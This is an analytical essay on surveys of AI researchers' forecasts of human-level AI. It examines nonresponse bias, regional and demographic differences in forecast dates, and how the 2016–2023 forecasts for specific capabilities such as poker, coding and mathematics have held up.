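A response rate of 15% biases a survey's results only if non-respondents would have answered differently, and if the difference is large, even a 60% rate can mislead. *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, reviewed 59 studies that had measured this bias in other surveys and found that the response rate poorly predicted its size. The bias also varied a great deal between questions in the same survey, so a sample could represent the field well on one subject and badly on another.

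The strongest assumption is that opinions about AI have no connection with who responds. The average for the list would then be 50%, give or take ordinary sampling error. A more cautious approach is to assume that the connection is limited. Suppose that people who expect HLMI before 2047 are k times as likely to respond as people who expect it later. If they make up a share s of the respondents, their share of the whole list is

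s / (s + k(1 − s)).

With s = 50% and k = 1.5, this gives 40%. If people who expect HLMI later are instead the ones keener to respond, it gives 60%. The table shows the results for several ratios.

| Largest ratio between people's chances of responding | Share of the list expecting HLMI before 2047 | 50% date for the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 50% | 2047 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 2042 to 2068 |
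| 2 | 33% to 67% | 2038 to 2082 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 2034 to 2100 |
| No limit | 7.5% to 92.5% | Almost any year, or never |

The dates in the last column are rough. With a ratio of 1.5, the average for the whole list reaches 50% in the year when the respondents' own average is at 40% or 60%, depending on who was more willing to answer. The years come from drawing straight lines between the dates Adamczewski gives for 20%, 50% and 80% on the published curve. They also assume the extreme case in which everyone is certain either that HLMI will have arrived by a given year or that it won't. Most researchers are less sure, so the same ratio would move the real date by less.

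Differences in response rates between demographic groups suggest which rows are realistic. Women and industry staff responded at about 10% and everyone else at 15% or somewhat more, a ratio of about 1.5 or slightly higher. If opinions about timing affect participation about as much as gender or employer, the date for the whole list should lie between the early 2040s and the late 2060s. A ratio of 3 would require opinions to affect participation far more than any trait the organisers measured. That seems unlikely because the invitation was vague and offered payment, but the survey data can't rule it out.

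The change in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more reliable than either survey's forecast date. If the same kinds of people respond each time, their forecasts may be consistently too early or too late, but the change between surveys will be about right. The average probability of HLMI by 2060 rose from 50% to perhaps 60% in the fourteen months between the surveys. If nobody had changed their mind, people who expected HLMI early would have had to become at least 1.5 times as likely to respond, relative to everyone else, to produce that rise. The news about AI in 2023 may have led more people who were excited about it to respond, but probably not enough to explain the rise.

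### The dispute over who takes part

When Katja Grace presented the 2023 results in the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called lilly objected that a 15% response rate was too low to be informative. Lilly suspected that many AI researchers had ignored the survey because they were unconcerned about risk. The commenter pointed out that the medical journals *JAMA* and *BMJ* ask for response rates above 60% and 65%, and proposed writing to about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each.

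Another commenter on the AI Impacts post estimated how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. For the true share to be 20%, worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to respond as unworried ones. The commenter found that implausible, because the invitation was about progress and even the largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were only about 1.5-fold. With a difference of that size, the true share would be between about 30% and 50%.

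Grace, who leads the survey and so has a stake in its reputation, replied that the organisers had already tried offering $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly doubted this. Grace gave no figures, so the effect could have been due to chance. She has since written in the FAQ that paying some people much more than $50 could help measure the bias, which is close to lilly's suggestion.

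Other critics have focused on who runs the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as an organisation with a focus on existential risk. In another forum discussion, *2022 AI expert survey results*, a reader asked whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, had influenced who took part in 2022. Someone conceded in reply that there was probably no data on this.

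According to the later FAQ, Grace sent the 2022 invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including MIRI's, the University of Oxford's and none at all, and the different logos drew similar response rates. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

A logo can attract researchers who worry about AI and put off an equal number who don't, which would change the sample without changing the response rate. Even a careful comparison of response rates would not have revealed this, so the organisers would need to compare the answers people gave under each logo.

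Grace also argues that researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else. This is good evidence that respondents already committed to worrying about AI did not produce that result. It is weaker evidence about the HLMI timing forecasts, because a person can expect human-level AI soon without worrying about it. Anyone with the published data could run the same check on timing by looking separately at respondents who had hardly considered when HLMI would arrive.

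The complaint about the organisers would be weaker if an independent team found the same opinions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), based on Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, reports that 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. The 2022 ESPAI also found 68%, and the 2023 round found 70%. But the surveys described safety differently, and the teams were not fully independent because Zhang had helped to write up the first ESPAI. The two teams' surveys may also have attracted the same kinds of volunteers.

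Some people refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 the organisers gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only twelve people used it, two of whom wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research. The FAQ lists two worries, that the survey would help campaigns to slow AI down and that attention to long-term risks would crowd out more systemic problems, without attributing either to a particular person. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that people with such motives could make up about 10% of non-respondents. She thinks this unlikely, and expects the effect on the results would be small even if it were true.

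The poll's figure of 10% of non-respondents would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. By a rough calculation, if all of them saw no chance of HLMI and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the average probability for 2047 would fall slightly, from 50% to about 46%. But the curve is so flat after 2047 that the 50% date could be as much as ten years later.

Surveyors could learn more by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random and following up by phone or in person with one short question about HLMI. More invitations of the same kind won't resolve the dispute, because they would attract the same kinds of people. If half of the sample answered, they could represent half of the 85% who didn't respond. The unknown share of the list would fall to 42.5%, and the range of 7.5% to 92.5% would narrow by half. Müller and Bostrom tried something similar with 28 people, but got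 only three answers.

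## Do forecasts differ by region, seniority and subfield?

In the 2016 ESPAI, respondents who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. Later surveys found a gap in the same direction. They found no reliable difference in forecast dates by seniority, workplace, venue or gender, but they often had too few people in each group to detect one.

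### The regional gap

Grace and colleagues defined region by where respondents took their undergraduate degree, as a stand-in for country of origin. Many of the Asian respondents had since moved to other continents to study or work. Forecasts from the two largest national groups differed slightly more than those from the regions, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

Zhang and colleagues, who used the same definition in 2019, note that it can misidentify the nationality of up to 20% of people. Such errors put some people in the wrong group, which would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

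| Survey | People who gave HLMI dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 80 from Asia and 65 from North America | Asia 30 years, North America 74 |
| 2019 | 94 from Asia and 67 from North America | Asia's wait about 38% shorter than North America's |
| 2022 | 461 from all regions | Asia significantly earlier than North America, size not given |
| 2023 | 624 from Asia and 985 from elsewhere | Asia 11 years earlier than all other regions combined |

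The 2016 group sizes are estimates based on each region's share of all respondents. The announcement of the 2024 results gives no HLMI dates, so it doesn't show whether the gap persisted.

The gap seems to have shrunk from 44 years to 11, but the first figure compares Asia with North America and the second compares Asia with everyone else. Everyone's dates had also moved closer by 2023. A rough calculation puts the two rounds on the same footing by treating the overall wait as a weighted average of the groups' waits. About a third of respondents came from Asia in 2016 and 39% in 2023. The overall waits of 45 and 24 years then imply the following:

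- **2016:** 30 years for people from Asia and about 52 for everyone else.
- **2023:** about 17 years for people from Asia and 28 for everyone else.

In both rounds, the Asian group's predicted wait was roughly 60% of everyone else's. The gap in years shrank mainly because all the predicted waits became shorter.

In 2016, Europeans expected to wait about 1.7 times as long for human-level AI as Asians did, and North Americans about 1.7 times as long as Europeans. It is therefore as reasonable to ask why North Americans gave such late dates as why Asians gave such early ones.

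### Seniority, workplace and gender

Both teams used regression, which estimates how one trait relates to the forecast while holding other traits fixed. They predicted the logarithm of the number of years until a person's 50% date. If a trait has a coefficient b with a standard error s, it multiplies the expected wait by e^b, and the 95% range runs from

e^(b − 1.96s) to e^(b + 1.96s).

The 2019 sample included only 25 women, so the estimated difference between their forecasts and men's is very uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' coefficient for respondents who were not men is −0.369, with a standard error of 0.270. This means an expected wait 0.69 times as long as men's, or 31% shorter, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 1.17 times. If men gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, the equivalent date for women could be anywhere from 2036 to 2067, so the data are consistent with no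 difference.

The table converts other published coefficients in the same way. For citations and years since starting a PhD, it compares people one standard deviation apart.

| Comparison | Survey | Difference in wait | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia with North America | 2016 | 65% shorter | 77% to 47% shorter |
| Asia with North America | 2019 | 38% shorter | 60% to 2% shorter |
| Women with men | 2016 | 22% shorter | 64% shorter to 68% longer |
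| More citations with fewer | 2016 | 10% shorter | 30% shorter to 17% longer |
| More years since starting a PhD with fewer | 2016 | 10% longer | 15% shorter to 42% longer |
| Academia with industry | 2019 | 9% longer | 22% shorter to 53% longer |

Only the regional ranges exclude zero. The 2016 figure for women probably comes from about 14 people, since women made up 5.4% of respondents and 259 people answered about HLMI. The workplace comparison included 223 academics and 87 people in industry or other jobs, and counted some people in both groups.

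Zhang and colleagues say the Asian group's predicted wait was 49% shorter, and that the fixed-probabilities form of the question produced a wait 57% shorter than the fixed-years form. They seem to have read the coefficients directly as percentages. Converted properly, the coefficients give differences of 38% or 39% for region, depending on the model, and 43% for the form of the question.

In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues again found that neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on forecast HLMI dates. They split respondents into quarters by each measure, with 53 to 63 people per quarter for citations and 36 to 65 for time in the field. If individual probabilities for a given year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average for 57 people has a margin of error of about 9 points. Senior and junior researchers' forecasts could therefore differ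 by a decade without the difference being statistically significant.

Seniority made little difference to views about the consequences of HLMI either. Among all respondents, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. The share was 59% among people with more than 1,000 citations and 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field. The median estimate was 5% among both academics and industry staff. Women expected less extreme outcomes than men, whether good or bad.

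### Subfield and prior thought

The surveys compare publication venues more often than subfields, though venue is only a rough guide to subfield. In 2023, researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had published only at the other four venues gave 50% dates for HLMI that differed by only a quarter of a year. Their forecasts were also within 0.6 years of each other for all but two of the 32 older tasks. For FAOL, the gap was 6.3 years, which is small compared with an expected wait of 93 years. Because of random variation, the survey could still have missed a real difference of two or three years for HLMI.

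Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 median of 2057 with Walsh's 2017 results, which were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for robotics experts. They concluded that researchers outside machine learning had similar views on timing. They called Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs, but it asked about most human professions instead of every task. Machine-learning researchers might have given an earlier date for Walsh's easier milestone, so the real gap between the fields could be larger.

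In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, forecasts from people at the human-level AI conference differed more clearly from those of other researchers, but that may reflect their interest in the subject more than their technical specialty.

There is less evidence about how having thought about timing before affects the dates people give. The 2019 survey asked about a related trait, familiarity with AI safety. The 102 people with high familiarity did not give significantly different dates from the 85 with medium or the 71 with low familiarity, and the estimated difference was towards later dates among the more familiar. This counts against the idea that people who follow debates about AI risk are responsible for the early forecasts, though people can be familiar with safety research without having thought about timing.

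For 2023, Grace and colleagues report how the amount of thought respondents had given to the social effects of human-level AI relates to the consequences they expected, but not to the dates they forecast. Two of the results conflict. In one table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about these effects gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In another, the median chance given by people who had thought more is 5%. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the median must also be above 10%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or describe a different group. Answers to separate questions about extinction suggest a smaller difference, with a median of 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought little. This difference doesn't show that thinking about the subject raises people's estimates, because people who are already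 worried have more reason to think about it.

### Why subgroup results can mislead

Subgroups in large surveys can be very small. The 2023 comparison by citations covers just 229 people, probably because the organisers looked up public data such as citations for only 369 respondents, and not every respondent gave dates for HLMI.

Random assignment can also leave small groups unevenly split between the two forms of the timing question. If 25 women each have an even chance of getting either form, there is a 23% chance that at least 16 will get the same one. In 2019 the fixed-probabilities form shortened predicted waits by 43%, so giving it to 16 of the 25 would make the group's typical predicted wait about 8% shorter than an even split would. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for women hardly changed when they accounted for the question's form, so an uneven split did not cause the difference they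 found.

Testing many traits creates a different risk. Zhang and colleagues' fullest model has 16 terms. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

One of their significant results may be an accident of this kind. In a smaller model, people whose answer about AI safety was missing gave earlier dates than everyone else.

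Holm's correction guards against chance findings by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With 16 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.003. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their results remain significant after the correction. The regional difference has a p-value of about 0.04, which is much too high. Their text and table are also inconsistent about whether region remains significant at the usual 0.05 level in the fullest model.

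A difference can be real even if it fails the correction. The effect of question form also narrowly fails it in 2019, yet that effect appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the ESPAI. The regional gap has similar support. In 2016, the coefficient for North America was five times its standard error, which would pass easily, and later surveys were testing for a difference that researchers had already found.

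Neither career stage nor the other measured traits can explain much of the regional gap. If researchers from Asia were younger on average, an effect of age could look like an effect of region. But the 2016 gap remained after Grace and colleagues held seniority, citations, gender and the form of the question fixed. In 2019, adding workplace, citations and other traits changed the estimate only from 38% to 39%. Regression is less helpful for separating the effects of seniority and citations, because researchers usually gain both together.

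### What could explain the regional gap?

Neither team ran an experiment to find the cause, so the remaining explanations rest on indirect evidence.

Respondents who grew up speaking another language might read an English phrase such as "every task" less strictly, which could explain the regional difference. However, everyone in these samples had published at English-language conferences. In 2019, 39% of respondents had studied in Asia but only 12% worked there, so at least two-thirds of the Asian group worked elsewhere, mostly in places where they would use English every day. A survey could test this explanation directly by giving a random half of Chinese-speaking respondents the questionnaire in Chinese.

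The 2016 forecasts for particular jobs may help show whether people read the questions differently. The table gives the predicted number of years until there is a 50% chance that AI could do each job.

| Milestone | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
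| FAOL | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| HLMI | 30 | – | 74 | 2.5 |

The gap is largest for HLMI, the most abstract milestone, and almost vanishes for truck driving. This pattern could arise if many Asian respondents overlooked the word "every", or if they understood the question and expected one general system to master everything at once. Neither explanation fits the large gap for retail sales well. Only 97 people answered about FAOL and the jobs, roughly 25 to 30 from each of these regions, so the ranking of the ratios could easily be due to chance.

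A more ambitious research culture in Asian laboratories could also explain the regional difference, but most of the Asian group in 2019 worked elsewhere. Habits from their early training could still influence them. Zhang and colleagues recorded where people studied and where they worked, so comparing Asian graduates who stayed in Asia with those who left would be a useful first test, though each group would be small.

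General optimism about technology would explain only some of the 2023 answers from Asia. The median respondent from Asia gave a 15% chance to an extremely good outcome from HLMI, compared with 10% for North Americans, and a lower chance to a moderately bad one. But when asked directly about AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster, the Asian group gave a median of 10%, twice the North American and European figure, whereas optimists should have given a lower one. Both answers would make sense if respondents from Asia expected AI to become more powerful, with larger effects in either direction, but this doesn't explain why they would expect that.

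## How accurate have researchers' predictions of specific capabilities been?

In 2016, AI researchers forecast when AI would be able to do a set of narrow tasks. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) found that AI could do ten of the tasks by March 2023, compared with the nine the researchers had expected, and judged that they had done fairly well. Three years later, the forecasts look less accurate. Researchers predicted dates that were decades too late for mathematical achievements and too early for some physical tasks.

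### When can a forecast be judged?

A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2030. She would not be wrong if it arrived in 2026, or if it still had not arrived by 2031, because her forecast gave both outcomes a real chance.

A long list of tasks is also bound to include some that AI can do earlier than expected. If researchers gave each of the ESPAI's 39 tasks a 5% chance of being achieved within three years, AI should achieve about two of them in that time. A journalist could report both as surprises to the experts, even though the forecasts were accurate.

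Judging a set of forecasts means checking whether they are calibrated. About 70% of the milestones given a 70% chance of arriving by some year should have arrived by then. The check needs many milestones. If 20 independent milestones each have a 50% chance, 10 should arrive on average, but any number from 6 to 14 would be unremarkable. AI milestones aren't independent, since one new method can make several achievable at once, so the range is wider.

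The Brier score puts accuracy into one number. If pᵢ is the probability given to milestone i by a chosen date, and oᵢ is 1 if it has arrived and 0 if it hasn't, the score for n milestones is

Brier = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n.

Lower is better, and anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Here is an invented example with four milestones:

| Milestone | Forecast | Arrived? | Squared error |
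|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| School essay | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Laundry | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Go | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average error is 0.225, slightly better than guessing. A single disputed verdict can change this average more than a real difference in forecasting skill. If a more generous judge decided that a robot had folded laundry well enough, the laundry error would fall to 0.16 and the average to 0.175.

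### Why early arrivals are easier to notice

Scoring only the milestones that have already arrived makes forecasts look too late. For example, experts might give each of four milestones a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If two arrive after 4 and 7 years and the others after 14 and 25, the forecasts are well calibrated, because half the milestones arrived within ten years. But someone who checks after eight years and counts only the arrivals will find that they came six and three years early and conclude that the experts are too cautious.

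The remedy is to score every milestone as of a set date, including those not yet reached. Even then, some questions may have no answer yet. Prieto (2023) scored AI forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. By June 2023, only 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The forecasts ranged from six months to more than six years ahead, so the score probably reflects short-range forecasts more than long-range ones.

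The same bias affects any assessment of the ESPAI today. If a milestone forecast for 2050 was reached in 2025, the error is already known, but if the milestone is not reached until 2075, the error will not be known until after 2050.

### A score for the 2016 forecasts

Levermore avoided this bias by scoring the 2016 survey's forecasts for narrow tasks against the status of each task on March 1, 2023. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every date had been later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 if every date had been sooner by the same factor. As of March 2023, the forecasts showed no large bias towards early or late dates.

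The score is less impressive as evidence that researchers knew which tasks would come first. The survey had 32 narrow tasks. Someone who knew that ten of them would be feasible by 2023, but not which ten, could have given each a 31% chance and scored

0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21.

That person would have needed hindsight to know the total, which the researchers predicted nearly correctly without it. But the researchers apparently had little ability to tell which tasks would be achieved early and which late.

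The date of the scoring matters too, because OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks later.

### What counts as achieving a task?

Levermore admits that his verdicts were somewhat subjective. Two days after publishing, he changed his verdicts on StarCraft and explaining game moves, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

The dispute about game moves shows how hard the wording can be to apply. The milestone requires AI to explain a machine's moves "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman", for any computer game that the machine plays well. In the forum discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a reader argued that AI had probably done this, citing a Meta system that negotiated in the board game Diplomacy and a chess game in which ChatGPT explained its moves before it began making impossible ones. Because an explanation only has to feel concise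 and complete, a plausible but false one might count. But success at two games isn't enough, since the milestone covers any game that a machine plays well.

ESPAI predictions are also hard to check because they concern when a task becomes feasible, not when someone does it. A public demonstration shows only that the task was feasible by that date. Without one, anyone checking the prediction has to guess whether the laboratories can't do the task or aren't interested.

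### The 2016 milestones ten years later

Grace and colleagues reported that for 20 of the 32 tasks, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of success was within ten years. All of those dates have now passed. The table below covers eleven of the 32 tasks and the job of truck driver, and several of its verdicts are debatable.

Published papers document some of the outcomes. Brown and Sandholm reported in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that their program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals. Vinyals and colleagues described AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the coding model Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the model earned top marks on a US history exam for advanced high-school students, which includes essays.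 *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest in which the best human scored 90.

| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus, 2019 | Probably met, though it never played a tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players using video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar, 2019 | Contested |
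| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots folded clothes slowly in 2024 | Forecast too early |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Codex, 2021 | Met early |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Large language models, about 2023 | Met, exact date contested |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No general demonstration by 2024 | Forecast too early |
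| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 | Met early |
| Do the whole job of a truck driver | 2027 | Driverless freight on a Texas route, 2025 | Not yet due |
| Beat the best Go players after as many games as they have played | 2034 | AlphaGo won in 2016 with far more practice | Not yet due |
| Write a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | No agreed test | Contested |
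| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | Met 25 years early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | AI solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026 | Contested |

The Go and StarCraft milestones are easy to misreport. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, before the survey began. The Go milestone is about learning from fewer games. AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games, while Lee had played about 50,000. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft players, but it received game data through a special interface and did not show it could beat the very best players half the time.

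The bestseller date depends partly on the analysis, since Zhang and colleagues give 2059 for the same sample. The prediction is also hard to test, because marketing and an author's fame help put a book on the list, and a good enough book by an unknown writer could never appear there.

Seven of the twelve predicted dates have passed. Of those seven milestones, AI has met four, two were late, and one is contested. That is about what calibrated forecasts would produce. The tasks involving language and code arrived on time or early, and the two that need robot hands arrived late or not at all. The largest errors are in mathematics, where researchers expected to wait more than thirty years.

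### How the dates moved in 2022 and 2023

Most of the task forecasts that the organisers compared between the 2016 and 2022 surveys had moved later, just before chatbots made several of the tasks look easy. Some of that movement was unavoidable, because the questions ask about years from the present and the organisers kept every old task on the list whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. A task dated to 2020 in the first survey had to move later in the 2022 survey, even if a machine could already do it.

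Forecasts for language tasks then moved earlier. Among respondents who gave years for set probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that the average predicted wait until AI could write a bestselling story fell by 6.1 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after removing the most extreme answers. The wait until it could give good answers to questions with no settled answer fell by 5.0 years. The waits for folding laundry, assembling LEGO and driving trucks each changed by less than a year, and none of those changes was statistically significant. Researchers seem to have recognised that the new systems could write but could not do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

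Truck driving is the clearest example of a forecast that kept moving later. In 2016, the typical respondent gave it a 50% chance of being automatable within ten years. In 2023, after seven more years of work on self-driving vehicles, the combined forecast still put that point slightly more than ten years away. Aurora, an American company, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but the surveys' milestone requires machines to do the entire job better and more cheaply than people.

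### The 2023 forecasts for 2028

The preprint on the 2023 survey, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), highlights three tasks that respondents collectively gave at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI by 2028. With more than a year to go, AI has done two of them and arguably the third.

- **Building a website that takes payments:** Coding agents can now write the visible pages, the server software and the payment connection from a specification. The milestone says nothing about how large or how busy the site has to be.
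- **Fine-tuning a language model:** An agent has to download an open model and improve its score on a chosen benchmark without further help. This is a low bar, because any improvement counts, and agents have passed it.
- **Imitating a popular musician:** Experienced listeners must be unable to tell the song from a new one by a particular artist. In a 2025 survey by the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos, 97% of people could not tell AI-made songs from human ones. But they were ordinary listeners, and the songs did not have to match a particular artist.

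These results only weakly support the forecasts. A 50% chance by 2028 allows for arrival in 2025, but if most of the tasks expected around 2028 arrive years early, the forecast dates were too late. One task that arrived early is finding and patching a security flaw in widely used open-source software. Researchers expected it in the early 2030s, near the end of the tasks they predicted within ten years. In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, though people reviewed the fixes before submitting them.

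### Mathematics

Researchers' largest errors have been in mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast in the 2024 round was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).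 The proof came 28 years before the median date researchers had predicted.

Other forecasters also expected a longer wait, but their questions differed in how much human help they allowed:

| Source | What AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2024 | Solve a long-standing problem "without more input from humans" | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem | 10% by 2027, 60% by 2040 |
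| Metaculus | Solve one independently, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal | 50% by December 2035 |

The proof clearly meets LEAP's condition, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as solving or substantially assisting. It fits the ESPAI's wording poorly, because Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). It doesn't meet the independence condition in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which had attracted only 17 forecasters.

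This hardly makes the 2054 forecast more accurate. Any long-standing problem on a list of famous ones counts for the ESPAI's question, and OpenAI had already announced a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, in September. A respondent who expected machines to need a mathematician's guidance in 2026 but not by 2030 would still have given a much earlier date than 2054.

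Forecasts for school-level mathematics had gone wrong in the same way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, according to Hadshar. The institute checked the near-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI experts had given an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

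The predicted dates for the olympiad, the Putnam and the Riemann hypothesis were all too late because of the same error. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematical reasoning.

### Experts, superforecasters and benchmarks

Experts were also more accurate than superforecasters on the tournament's other AI questions. Participants forecast the best scores that AI would reach by mid-2025 on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Experts assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the actual results, while superforecasters assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. Superforecasters also predicted a later date for advanced AI, 2060 compared with the experts' 2046.

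An earlier forecasting contest, organised by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, had the opposite result. Skilled forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and AI experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Neither group is reliably better, but both have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

More recently, LEAP's panelists also underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI passed that score before the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% a year before that date.

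The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon looked too low even sooner. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, the horizon was 1.5 hours, meaning AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take human experts that long. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

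The same experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 50% by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. At METR's long-run estimate of around seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027, so the experts' date implies a sharp slowdown.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. He didn't know in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when their growth was closer to exponential. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in six months might reach 8% in the next six, but someone adding two points each time would predict 6%. The gap grows with each further doubling, though doubling has to stop as a score nears 100%.

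Forecasts of economic effects have held up better. Most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

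His review covers only about 18 months of unusually fast progress, and he chose which forecasts to include. Forecasters who predicted the fastest progress will look best in any such period, whether they had good reasons or were just optimistic. For example, he finds that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, but they might do badly in a slower period.

### What does this imply for HLMI?

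The record on narrow tasks is, in Levermore's view, probably "somewhat informative" about longer forecasts. The same researchers answered both kinds of question, and a group that couldn't see five years ahead would deserve little trust about the next thirty. But his results leave a lot of room for error even if HLMI forecasts are as good as those for tasks. His test rejected dates that were 1.5 times as far away or 1.5 times closer. Applying those factors to the 24-year wait from the 2023 survey gives

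2023 + 24/1.5 = 2039 and 2023 + 24 × 1.5 = 2059.

A record like the one from 2016 to 2023 would therefore not narrow the HLMI date to less than about twenty years.

The errors since 2023 don't justify moving the HLMI date as much earlier as the dates for mathematics. Researchers had ranked research mathematics among the hardest tasks on the list and expected AI to master it at about the same time as HLMI arrived. AI mastered it so early that it is no longer likely to be among the last tasks automated, and anyone who based a late HLMI date on mathematics should choose an earlier one. But HLMI also requires machines to wire houses, repair pipes and fold laundry more cheaply than people, and researchers have been too optimistic about physical tasks. If machines master those tasks last, further progress in mathematics won't bring HLMI closer unless the same systems also speed up the development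 of robots.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between researchers' forecasts for specific tasks and their forecasts for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so accuracy on tasks does not identify the best HLMI forecasters.

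## What do researchers expect to follow human-level AI?

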